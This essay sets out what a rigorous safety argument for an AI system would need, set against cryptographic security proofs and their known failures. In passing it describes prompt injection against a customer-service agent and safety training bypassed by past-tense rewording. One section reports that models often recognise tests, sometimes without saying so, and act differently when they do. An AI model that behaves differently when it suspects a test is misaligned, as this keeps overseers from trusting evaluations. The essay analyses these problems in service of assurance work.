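# What counts as a rigorous safety argument for an AI system, compared with formal security proofs

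## What must an argument that an AI system is safe establish?

A safety argument for an artificial intelligence (AI) system reasons from evidence to the conclusion that people can use the system without unacceptable harm. Developers need one to decide whether to release a system, and regulators and customers need one to decide whether to believe the developer. Two older fields offer models for such an argument. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries write assurance cases (or safety cases), which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Cryptographers write security proofs, which show mathematically that anyone who breaks a scheme could also break some stated assumption.

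Little in AI so far matches either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, while computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. Developers usually offer a mixture of test results, descriptions of safeguards and expert opinion. How much this mixture establishes depends first on the claim it has to support.

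### A customer-service agent

Suppose that a retailer puts an AI agent in charge of its customer-service inbox. The agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text) with tools to search the firm's customer records and send messages. The retailer claims that no customer's records reach anyone unauthorised. This is a safety claim, meaning a statement that a named system, used in a stated setting, will not cause a stated harm more often than a stated limit, which here is zero.

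The claim can fail even when nobody attacks the system. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, took a standard retail customer-service benchmark and added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the person asking for help. When the search tool returned the wrong customer first, the older models in the study changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. An agent that confuses two accounts this way could just as easily give one customer's address to the other.

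### Safety and security

A leaked record does the same harm whether the cause is an accident or an attack, but an argument that a system prevents leaks needs different evidence for each. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent: safety concerns unintended harm, and security concerns resistance to deliberate attack. The paper illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can append a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which the receiver recomputes to check for changes caused by noise. An adversary who rewrites the message can compute a new checksum to match, so stopping her requires a code that depends on a secret key. A low error rate over a thousand ordinary messages is therefore decent evidence that the checksum handles noise, but almost no evidence that it would stop an adversary, who can search for weak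 points.

For the retailer, a mix-up between two customers is a safety failure. A security failure might occur when the agent follows an instruction in an incoming email to forward the customer list to an outside address. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. Usage of the two words varies. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report counted malicious use under safety, whereas *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that engineers have historically kept safety cases and security cases separate. It is clearest to use safety to mean the absence of unacceptable harm from any cause, and security to mean that no adversary succeeds. The retailer's safety claim then includes a security claim, since an attacker who obtains a record has caused the harm that the safety claim rules out.

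### Deductive and inductive support

If the premises of a deductive argument are true, its conclusion must be true, whereas the premises of an inductive argument only make its conclusion probable or credible. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expect safety cases to combine both kinds of argument, as the retailer's would.

Suppose that every message the agent sends passes through a filter that blocks any message containing data from an account other than the recipient's. Then the agent never messages one customer's data to another account. Records could still reach someone unauthorised if an impostor has taken over the recipient's account, or if the agent pastes a record into a support ticket that outsiders can read. To rule this out, the argument also needs the premises that only the customer controls the account and that messages are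 the agent's only way of passing information on. The conclusion then follows, and the only remaining doubt is whether the premises are true. Testing can check whether the filter catches every paraphrase of a home address, for example, and the results support the filter premise inductively.

In computer security, this gap is called the inductive-deductive split, a term that *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) adopts from earlier writers. A proof concerns a formal model, whereas statements about the running system rest on observation. Comparisons are also inductive. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a type of argument that infers a system is safe because it is no worse than some baseline, which for the retailer might be its human staff.

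The study of same-name customers contains both kinds of support. Let p₁ be the probability that an agent acts before asking the user anything when one record matches the request, and p₂ the same probability when two records match. Zhao and colleagues prove that if every lookup open to the agent returns results with the same distribution in both cases, then p₁ = p₂. This holds because each step the agent takes depends only on the transcript so far, the transcripts start out the same, and each lookup adds any given text with the same probability in both cases. If the lookup results are similar but not identical in distribution, p₁ and p₂ differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of transcripts, which is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of transcripts.

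The result holds for every possible agent, so better training cannot make up for a search tool that hides the second customer. It does not establish how often a real retailer has two customers with the same name. The figure of a quarter, by contrast, was measured on particular models in a particular benchmark, and applying it to a real shop requires an inductive inference.

### Four strengths of claim

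The retailer could make four claims about leaks that sound alike but differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that nobody has seen a leak. This claim covers only the past, and it would be true even of an agent that nobody had tested. Feakins and colleagues complain that much current work on safety cases for advanced AI amounts to something similar, that the developer looked for problems before release and could not find any. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one step in the safety argument.

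A stronger claim is that leaks are rare in tests, for instance that the agent leaked a record in fewer than one in 1,000 test conversations. This claim includes a rate and the set of conversations it describes.

The retailer's customers care whether leaks will be rare in use. To infer this from test results, the argument needs the further premise that the tests resemble the use, and the failure rate can depend heavily on whether they do. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave agents requests that matched two records equally well, such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named passenger, and varied what the search tool returned. When the tool showed one record and a count of two, the three newest models in the study (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) never went ahead. When it returned only the first match, with no sign of another, the same models went ahead in 93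 to 100% of runs. The models had almost no evidence of the ambiguity, so the researchers treat this as a test of the tool more than of the model. But a tester using the first tool would have reported a failure rate of zero to a firm that had installed the second.

The strongest claim is that a leak is impossible. It covers every conversation, including ones no tester thought of, so no number of successful tests can establish it. A deductive argument can establish it, but only for a mathematical description of the system and under stated assumptions.

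A reader of a safety argument needs to know both what it claims and how much confidence to place in that claim. A weaker claim is sometimes the better one to make. Barrett and colleagues write that a developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk at all and accept rather low confidence in the argument, or can claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is no more than some percentage, and perhaps argue for that with more confidence. They compare this to weather forecasting, where "sunny all day tomorrow" is the claim and the forecaster's record of being right 19 times out of 20 is the confidence.

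### Five tests of rigour

Böhme describes a formal guarantee as showing that specified properties hold within a specified model of the system if specified assumptions are met. These terms transfer well to other arguments. The properties, model and assumptions, together with the adversary and the chance of correction, give five tests for any safety argument, whether it consists of equations or prose.

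1. Is the claim precise about the system, the setting and the harm? People who ask whether an AI system is safe commonly hear that "it depends", as *On the Meaning of AI Safety* observes, for example on where and how someone uses it. The retailer has to name the model, its instructions and its tools, since a change of search tool alone can move the result from one extreme to the other. It also has to say which disclosures count as leaks.

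2. Is the threat model stated? A threat model describes who or what might cause the failure, what they can do and what counts as their success. An honest customer with a common name, an impostor who knows a victim's zip code and a criminal who plants instructions in an email are three different threats, and an argument that covers the first may be worthless against the third.

3. Are the assumptions explicit? Barrett and colleagues work through a hypothetical claim that a developer would take a dangerous system offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack. Claims about the duration of each stage do not add up to seven days unless the stages also follow one another without delay. Once somebody has written that condition down, a reviewer can ask whether it is true.

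4. Does the conclusion follow? *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, recommends that every step should eventually be deductive, partly because asking why a step falls short is a systematic way to find defeaters, i.e. specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Words that shift their meaning are a common fault. If "unauthorised" means "not logged in" in the tests and "not entitled to the information" in the claim, the tests support some other claim.

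5. Could an outsider find the argument wrong? The retailer should be able to say in advance what observation would refute it, and somebody without a stake in the answer should be able to go and look. Barrett and colleagues want challengers from outside the company because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Such people need access to the agent and its logs, and developers keep much of this kind of information to themselves.

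An argument that passes all five may still rest on a false premise. The reader will at least know where to look for it.

### Why AI makes the task hard

In an ordinary customer database, a programmer writes the line of code that checks whether a user may open a record, and a reviewer can read that line. A language model contains no such line. Training adjusts billions or trillions of numerical weights until the model's outputs do well on a mathematical objective, which often captures only part of what the developer wants, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. For example, an objective that rewards predicting the next word does not directly reward being helpful or discreet. Developers add further training for safety, but it may not carry over to every input, and researchers have bypassed it by putting a harmful request into the past tense. The retailer can tell its agent never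 to disclose another customer's data, but nobody can determine from the weights whether the agent will always comply. Deductive arguments are easier to build for the filter and the login system around the model because these are still conventional software.

Whether an action is "unauthorised" depends on its context. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) described, for each of the 45 attack tasks in two agent-security benchmarks, a routine situation in which a legitimate user would want the same action. For example, sending a person's passport and bank details to an outside address could be theft, but it could also be part of a visa application. A list of forbidden messages therefore cannot define a leak, because the definition has to account for who asked, for what purpose, and where the information came from.

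Attempts to define the property show how much detail a definition needs. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) defines "private content disclosure" with lists of inclusions, exclusions and near misses. A failed attempt to read a protected file, for example, belongs to a different category. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), some customers ask a question whose answer appears beside a confidential figure, such as the company's internal discount guidance, and a correct reply must neither reveal the figure nor deny that it exists. Two of the tasks depend on a written rule about a renewal risk score, which a correct reply withholds in one task and discloses in the other. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests whether agents disclose personal information inappropriately, warns that its labels reflect judgements that may vary between cultures, organisations and users.

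Developers can also miss a requirement entirely, even one that seems obvious in hindsight. Böhme cites an image-cropping tool that Google released with its Android phone software in 2018. The tool should have deleted the data that users cropped out, but five years later security researchers found that it only marked the data as cropped and left it in the file. A user who had cropped a credit card number out of a picture might therefore have shared it anyway.

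The last difficulty is that an AI system may behave differently when tested. One reason is that many benchmarks wipe the agent's memory between tasks, as Siu and colleagues point out, so they cannot catch an agent that reads one customer's email on Monday and mentions its contents to another customer on Friday. Models can also often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guesswork. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of three commercial families.

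It is less clear whether models act on the difference. *SayDo* (2026), a study that includes models controlling simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% when it did not, though this is only a correlation. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence in both directions, including work in which adding remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on its answers. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one outside group that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because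 the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

A model may recognise a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues report figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, for two successive versions of Anthropic's Claude. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the rate at which the model identified a test when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate at which it mentioned one unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. The researchers then trained a model to print a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning, and tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activity. None of the three families of methods they tried predicted it reliably. A developer who uses test results to argue that a model will be safe in real use must therefore assume that the model treats tests and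 real use alike, and does not yet have a dependable way to check.

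## What does a security proof in cryptography prove?

In cryptography, as in AI, testing can miss attacks because an attacker can try whatever the tester left out. A security proof covers every attacker who keeps within stated limits, including those whose methods nobody has thought of yet, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Barak (2017), in *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography*, credits this approach with turning cryptography from something like alchemy, in which designers relied on obscurity, into a science with well-defined security properties.

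### The parts of a proof

Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, divide a security proof into four parts. The first is a complete description of the protocol, including how users choose their keys and what they check in the messages they receive. The second defines the adversary by her goal, the ways she can interact with the protocol and her computing power. The third states the assumptions, for example that factoring large integers is hard. The fourth is the formal proof, which shows that if an adversary could reach her goal, one of the assumptions would be false. Koblitz and Menezes add that, ideally, the researchers then interpret the theorem so that the assurance they give practitioners matches exactly what they proved.

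The two had by then been criticising published proofs for fifteen years, and they dislike the word itself. Non-specialists take a "proof" to be certain and do not expect to read it, whereas any well-educated person can question an "argument". They still value proofs, because ruling out some categories of attack lets testers concentrate on the others and on the assumptions. (It also saves attackers from wasting their time.)

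### Security as a guessing game

Cryptographers count an encryption scheme as broken if an adversary can tell which of two messages of her own choosing was encrypted. They set her this task because much harder ones would let schemes that leak information count as secure. If she had to recover the key, a scheme that protected its key but revealed half of every message would count as secure. If she had to recover a whole message, a secure scheme could still reveal whether a broker's order was to buy or to sell.

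*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) defines a version called left-or-right. A referee picks a secret key at random and tosses a coin. The adversary then submits pairs of messages. The two messages in each pair must have the same length, because a ciphertext usually reveals the length of its message. If the coin landed heads, the referee encrypts the left message of every pair, and if it landed tails, the right one. The adversary sees each ciphertext before choosing her next pair. After at most q pairs and a running time of at most t, she guesses how the coin landed.

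Anyone can guess correctly half the time, so the adversary breaks the scheme if her probability of success is at least 1/2 + ε, where ε is a margin that users would find unacceptable. Bellare and colleagues measure her success by her advantage, which runs from 0 for guesswork to 1 for certainty and equals 2ε when her probability of success is 1/2 + ε. A claim of security in this sense is that no adversary with time t and q queries has an advantage above some limit.

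The game rules out any scheme that always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The adversary submits the pair (A, A) and then the pair (A, B). If the two ciphertexts match, the referee is encrypting the left messages, and otherwise the right ones. She therefore wins every time with two queries. A secure scheme must add something that changes from one message to the next, such as a random number or a counter.

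The meaning of "secure" also depends on the game. In a harder version, the adversary may also have ciphertexts decrypted, except those the referee gave her, since decrypting them would reveal the answer. The scheme in the next example is provably secure in the first game but not in the second, where an adversary can flip one bit of the referee's ciphertext, have the altered version decrypted, and flip the same bit in the result to recover the original message.

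### One reduction, step by step

The example is a scheme that Bellare and colleagues analyse, simplified here to messages of one n-bit block. It uses a pseudorandom function f, which is selected by a secret key and whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random n-bit number r, called a nonce, and sends r together with f(r) ⊕ m. The operation ⊕ (XOR) compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The recipient also knows the key, so he computes f(r) and XORs it with f(r) ⊕ m to recover m.

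The proof first replaces f with a truly random function, in effect a table with an independent random entry for each possible input. As long as no nonce repeats, the scheme combines every message with a fresh random string, so the ciphertexts are random strings independent of the messages and the adversary can only guess. If a nonce repeats, the two ciphertexts share the same table entry. Combining them with ⊕ cancels that entry and leaves the ⊕ of the two messages, which is enough for the adversary to tell left from right.

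The adversary's advantage in this ideal case is therefore at most the probability that a nonce repeats. Among q nonces there are about q²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the probability of a repeat is at most about q²/2ⁿ⁺¹. The theorem, which also covers longer messages, gives a slightly looser limit of about q²/2ⁿ. This step makes no assumption about the adversary's computing power.

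The reduction deals with the real function, f. Suppose an adversary has advantage a against the scheme when the scheme uses f. Bellare and colleagues use this adversary to build a distinguisher, a program that has access to a box and must decide whether it contains f or a truly random function. The distinguisher acts as the referee in the adversary's game. It tosses a coin, and for each pair of messages the adversary submits, it picks a nonce, feeds it into the box, combines the output with the left or right message according to the coin, and returns the result. If the adversary guesses the coin correctly, the distinguisher answers that the box contains f. Otherwise, it answers that the function is random.

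When the box contains f, the adversary is playing exactly the real game, so she is right with probability 1/2 + a/2. When it contains a random function, she is right with probability at most 1/2 + (q²/2ⁿ)/2. The distinguisher's own advantage is the difference between the two. Let δ be the largest advantage that anyone with the same time and number of queries can have in telling f from a random function. The difference cannot exceed δ, and rearranging gives:

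a ≤ 2δ + q²/2ⁿ

The distinguisher runs the adversary without relying on how the attack works, so the result also applies to attacks that nobody has invented. If δ is small and q is not too large, no such attack exists.

Bellare and colleagues also show that the second term reflects a real weakness, since an adversary who waits for a repeated nonce has an advantage of at least 0.316 times the bound. Replacing the random nonce with a counter that never repeats removes the term, but the sender must then remember the counter's current value.

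### What the bound is worth

Modern ciphers such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) work on blocks of n = 128 bits. After q = 2⁴⁰ messages, about a trillion, the collision term is 2⁸⁰/2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸, or roughly one in 280 trillion. Using AES as the function f adds a correction of the same size, because a block cipher never gives the same output for two different inputs, but a random function sometimes does. The total is about 2⁻⁴⁷ plus 2δ.

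Older ciphers use 64-bit blocks. With q = 2³², the term is 2⁶⁴/2⁶⁴ = 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing because no advantage can exceed 1. That many blocks hold only 32 GB, which a fast connection can carry in under an hour. Practitioners knew about this limit but often disregarded it, because a collision reveals only a few bits and the attacker must already know some of the text.

Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, built a working attack, known as Sweet32, that exploits this limit. They attacked cipher block chaining, a mode that combines each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it, and for which Bellare and colleagues had proved a bound of the same form. When two ciphertext blocks are equal, the attacker learns the ⊕ of two message blocks. If she knows one of them, she can compute the other, which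 may be part of a secret. The researchers ran a script in a browser to make it send the same login cookie repeatedly, captured about 785 GB of traffic, and recovered the cookie in 38 hours. A similar attack on OpenVPN, a program for private network connections, took 19 hours.

The fault here was in the interpretation of the proofs, the stage that Koblitz and Menezes put last, and not in the proofs themselves. Bhargavan and Leurent quote a recommendation from the standards body ISO that treats an n-bit block cipher as safe as long as users change the key at least every 2^(n/2) blocks. After that many blocks, the probability of a collision is already about 39%.

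The bound contains actual numbers, so anyone could have done this arithmetic. Most earlier proofs were asymptotic, showing only that an adversary's chances become negligible as keys grow longer. An engineer cannot use such a result to work out whether a particular key length is enough or how often to change keys.

### The one-time pad

The bound still contains δ, and nobody has proved that δ is small for AES or any comparable cipher. The one-time pad has no such term in its bound. Sender and recipient share a random string k as long as the message m, and the ciphertext is m ⊕ k. For any message and any ciphertext of the same length, exactly one key encrypts that message to that ciphertext. All keys are equally likely, so every message produces every ciphertext with the same probability. The adversary's advantage is therefore exactly zero, however much computing power she has. The proof about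 customers with the same name also relied on the fact that an agent cannot react to a difference that never reaches it.

Even this proof depends on the premises that the key is random, secret and never used twice. These are hard to satisfy, because two people who want to exchange a terabyte must first share a terabyte of key by some other secure route. The scheme with nonces can be seen as a more practical version of the pad, in which both sides compute the pad f(r) from one short key. Because the key is short, the proof for this scheme needs a hardness assumption.

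The one-time pad's security proof covers only secrecy, and the pad does not prevent tampering. An attacker who knows where the amount appears in an encrypted payment order can flip bits of the ciphertext to change the amount without reading it.

### What the assumptions rest on

Almost everything else in cryptography depends on hardness assumptions, which are unproved statements that some computational problem cannot be solved with feasible resources. Nobody has even proved that P differs from NP, which roughly means that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check. Cryptographers instead have what Barak describes as a web of reductions from many schemes to a few simple, widely studied assumptions.

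The central assumption of secret-key cryptography is that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. These are called one-way functions, and cryptographers can use any one of them to construct pseudorandom functions, digital signatures and much else. Barak's main evidence that one-way functions exist is that there are many varied candidates, so if one were broken, many others would remain.

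Public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate without first sharing a key, is less well supported. Barak counts only two main families of schemes, one that depends on factoring and related problems, and another that depends on problems about lattices (regular grids of points) and error-correcting codes. He wrote in 2017 that there was no strong evidence that factoring is hard, and a large enough quantum computer would make it easy. He suggests that if somebody had found a fast factoring method in 1977, scientists might have concluded that public-key cryptography was impossible.

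For a cipher such as AES, the evidence that δ is small is the public record of attempts to break it. AES scrambles each block in repeated rounds, ten of them in the version with 128-bit keys. For more than a decade, cryptanalysts found it extremely difficult to improve on attacks against seven rounds. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) then presented the first attack that recovers the key of the full cipher. The attack takes about 2¹²⁶ steps, a little over a quarter of the work of trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, which is still far too many to carry out. NIST, the US standards agency, set up a board to re-examine its cryptographic standards in the light of new research. The board started with AES, and NIST published *Review of the AES* in 2021.

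This support is inductive, like a good record in tests, and a single new discovery could overturn it. But it is better than most test records because the design is public and stays the same from year to year. Researchers also treat any method faster than trying every key as a weakness worth publishing, even if no attacker could carry it out, so they can see the safety margin shrink long before it disappears.

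### Random oracles

Some proofs need an assumption that is known to be false. A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string that looks random. A proof in the random oracle model assumes that the hash function is a black box that returns an independent random answer to each new input and the same answer whenever an input is repeated. Everyone can query the box but nobody can look inside it, whereas the code of a real hash function is public.

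Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, showed that a scheme can be secure in the random oracle model but insecure when a real hash function replaces the oracle. Suppose engineers intend to use a particular hash function h. In a contrived scheme, a user who receives a message m queries the oracle on m and reveals his secret if the answer equals h(m). A random oracle almost never gives that answer, so the scheme is provably secure in the model. When the engineers replace the oracle with h, the answer always equals h(m), and the user reveals his secret to anyone who sends him a message.

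The engineers could avoid this trap by choosing the hash function at random after fixing the scheme. Canetti and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result by constructing encryption and signature schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real function that could replace it. The construction works because a real function has a short description, which an attacker can give the function as input.

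The three disagreed about the implications and published separate conclusions. Canetti called the model a bad abstraction. Goldreich allowed it only as a sanity check, since a scheme that fails in the model is certainly bad but one that passes may be bad too. Halevi still preferred standards built on schemes with proofs in the model, because the proofs eliminate a broad class of attacks. Koblitz and Menezes defended the model more strongly, arguing that after more than two decades the only failures were contrived protocols that broke obvious rules of good design.

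That defence has since become weaker. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) attacks a standard protocol, already in practical use, for proving that a computation was done correctly. In the protocol's original form, the verifier sends random challenges to the prover. A common technique called the Fiat-Shamir transform replaces the challenges with hash values so that nobody needs to interact, and the result is secure in the random oracle model. But for any real hash function, an attacker can rewrite a computation so that it behaves identically but the verifier accepts a proof of a false output. The attacker has to supply the rewritten computation, so the attack does not threaten every user of the protocol. Halevi's practical advice still holds, but contrived protocols are no longer the only ones that fail.

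### Choosing an assumption

A correct proof can still be worthless if it assumes too much. In the extreme case, researchers could assume that their scheme is secure and deduce that it is secure. In *Cryptographic Assumptions*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) saw the field moving in this direction, with a growing number of new assumptions that were hard to interpret and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes that used them. They hold as a principle that a hardness assumption should be independent of the construction whose security it supports. They follow Naor (2003), who sorted assumptions in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* by how easily someone could show them to be false.

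Koblitz and Menezes give a practical reason for the same rule. A cryptanalyst who disproves an assumption made for one scheme may not have broken the scheme, and its designers can quickly publish a new proof from a slightly different assumption. Few people will spend years on a problem with so little reward, so a lack of attacks on such an assumption is weak evidence for it. The lack of a fast factoring method is stronger evidence that factoring is hard, because so many people have wanted one.

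A security result also has to be stated with its assumptions. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions*, notes for a panel at a 2013 workshop, Goldreich insists that a theorist should never write "we have primitive P", but only "we have primitive P, assuming A". He accepts that practitioners will tell their bosses only that the scheme is secure.

### What AI safety lacks

To argue this way, an AI developer would first need a game. For the retailer's customer-service agent, a referee could store one of two versions of a customer's record that differ only in the home address, and an adversary could write to the agent and then guess which version is stored. The game would have to forbid some requests, since the customer herself may ask for her address. The encryption game similarly forbids requests to decrypt the referee's ciphertexts, and a computer can enforce that rule by comparing strings. The rule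 for the agent would depend on which requests are "authorised", and there is no such mechanical check for that. Even a good definition of this kind of leak would not cover the other harms that an agent can do. AI researchers have no agreed definition of breaking a system's safety that plays the role of the left-or-right game.

Besides a definition, the developer would need an assumption and a reduction that turns any successful attack on the agent into a solution to a problem that people have long tried and failed to solve. AI safety has no small, long-studied set of such problems. The obvious assumption is that the model obeys its instructions whatever an attacker writes, but this is close to the safety claim itself, so it fails Goldwasser and Kalai's test. It also concerns one set of weights, which the developer may replace within months, whereas cryptanalysts have been attacking the same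 cipher, AES, since before it became a standard in 2001.

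## How have systems with security proofs failed?

Attackers have broken many systems whose designers had published security proofs. Some of the proofs contained mistakes. Others were correct, but the real system differed from the one in the proof, the definition of security omitted something that attackers could use, or an assumption turned out to be false.

### Bluetooth pairing: a fault in the model

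Two Bluetooth devices, such as a phone and a laptop, agree on a secret key through a procedure called pairing, which Koblitz and Menezes describe in slightly simplified form. The procedure uses an elliptic curve, which is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ux + v modulo a large prime, plus one extra point that acts as zero. A fixed formula adds any two points to give a third. Computing aP, the sum of a copies of a public point P, is easy, but recovering a from aP seems to be hard. The phone picks a secret number a and sends A = aP, and the laptop picks a secret number b and sends B = bP. Both can then compute abP, and they use its x-coordinate as the key.

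An intruder who relays the messages could replace the points with her own. To prevent this, each device computes a six-digit number from the x-coordinates of A and B and two fresh random numbers, and shows it on its screen. The owner presses OK if both screens show the same number.

In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called "a rigorous proof of security" for this mode of pairing. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann found an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. The intruder changes only the y-coordinates, setting each to 0. The screens still match, because the six-digit numbers do not depend on y. The altered points lie on curves with different values of v, but the devices compute as usual because the addition formula does not involve v. On these curves, every even multiple of a point with y = 0 is zero. Many implementations store zero as (0, 0), so if a and b are both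 even, which has a probability of 25%, both devices end up with the key 0, which the intruder knows.

Lindell had proved the security of a different protocol from the one the devices ran. He treated the points as elements of an abstract group, which have no coordinates. In his version the six-digit numbers depend on the whole of A and B, so the screens would have differed with probability 0.999999.

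The devices could have stopped the attack by checking that every point they received was on the right curve. A proof can even lead designers to remove such checks. Koblitz and Menezes describe a designer who made a variant of another key-agreement protocol and dropped a validation step because his proof did not seem to need it. The original protocol included that step to prevent a known attack. His proof was flawed, and the same attack worked on some versions of the new protocol.

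### seL4: a fault in the definition

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and its developers wrote about 200,000 lines of computer-checked proof. In 2013 they proved that information can flow between programs only as a stated policy allows, which Böhme calls a milestone in software verification.

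Spectre, an attack that exploits how modern processors save time, appeared four years later. When a processor reaches a test whose outcome is not yet available, it predicts the outcome and continues executing. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but any data it fetched in the meantime stays in a fast memory called the cache. By timing later reads, an attacker can work out which data the processor fetched, and from that infer a secret. The proof concerned the values that programs can read or write, and its definition of a leak did not include information inferred from timing.

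Adding time to the definition is hard because, to recover the full guarantee, the seL4 project would have to define and prove the absence of a leak through each processor optimisation. Böhme points out that one rule would deal with Spectre (no running ahead at branches that depend on a secret) and another with a related attack called Meltdown (no dependence of cache hits and misses on a secret). But processors have many other optimisations, and manufacturers keep adding more.

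Security definitions have also failed by leaving out ordinary conditions of use. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot describe an attack on SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers that already had a security proof. The proof's definition ignored differences in how real servers report errors, and attackers used these differences to repeatedly extract small amounts of the hidden text. Koblitz and Menezes note that the classic definitions of secure encryption and signatures consider only one user. If an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance against each user and the attempts are independent, she has about a 63% chance of succeeding against at least one of a million users.

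### OAEP: a fault in the proof

RSA encryption needs some way of scrambling a message before encrypting it, and the best-known method is OAEP, which Bellare and Rogaway published in 1994. Let f be a function such as RSA, which anyone can compute but only the holder of the private key can invert, and let G and H be hash functions. To encrypt a message m, the sender picks a random r and computes:

s = (m followed by a row of zeros) ⊕ G(r)

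t = r ⊕ H(s)

The ciphertext is f(s, t). The recipient inverts f, computes r = t ⊕ H(s) and then s ⊕ G(r), and rejects the result if the zeros are missing.

Because of the zeros, an adversary should gain nothing from having other ciphertexts decrypted. If she makes up a ciphertext without following the procedure, the zeros will almost certainly be missing, and if she follows the procedure, she already knows the message. For seven years, cryptographers widely believed that this argument proved security in the harder version of the guessing game, which allows such decryptions.

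Victor Shoup noticed that the argument does not cover ciphertexts that the adversary makes by altering the referee's. Suppose f leaves s readable and hides only t, and anyone can turn the hidden form of t into the hidden form of t ⊕ d for any chosen d. Such an f can still be hard to invert, which is all the theorem required. The adversary flips some bits in the message part of s to get s′, and changes t by d = H(s) ⊕ H(s′). The recipient then computes the same r as before and finds the zeros in place. The altered ciphertext decrypts to m with the chosen bits flipped, and the adversary flips them back to recover m.

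RSA does not leave s readable in this way, and other cryptographers soon gave a new proof for OAEP with RSA, though with a looser bound. Users of the standard had been lucky. The 2004 encryption scheme OCB2 had a security proof and became an ISO standard in 2009, but researchers found practical attacks on it in 2018. Koblitz and Menezes therefore advise readers who learn of an error in a security proof to assume that a realistic attack exists until somebody shows otherwise.

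Even a correct proof would not have ruled out James Manger's 2001 attack on implementations of RSA with OAEP. He observed how long decryption took to fail, or which error message came back. As with seL4, the security definition did not include these observations.

### Autumn 2026: doubts about the assumptions

Researchers had disproved hardness assumptions before 2026, but most of Koblitz and Menezes's examples were then-new assumptions introduced for a particular kind of scheme. In one case, the designers claimed an attack would take at least 2⁸⁰ steps, but other researchers recovered the private key in five minutes. Research in 2026 also affected much older assumptions, and AI systems did much of it.

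In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that one of the company's models had found on HAWK, a signature scheme then under evaluation as a US standard. Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026) reports that HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and that the attack cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The designers withdrew the scheme, which no production system used.

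In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from a public list of challenges. The record had been 829 bits from 2020 until that month. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (PostQuantum.com, 2026), AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors. The advance was in engineering and used a known method, so it doesn't undermine the assumption that factoring is hard for large enough numbers, but it does weaken any guarantee for short keys. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of such processors could now attack 1,024-bit keys.

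In October, a mathematical discovery refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each. OpenAI's AI found a faster algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic published one of its own. Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it and have now lost that support.

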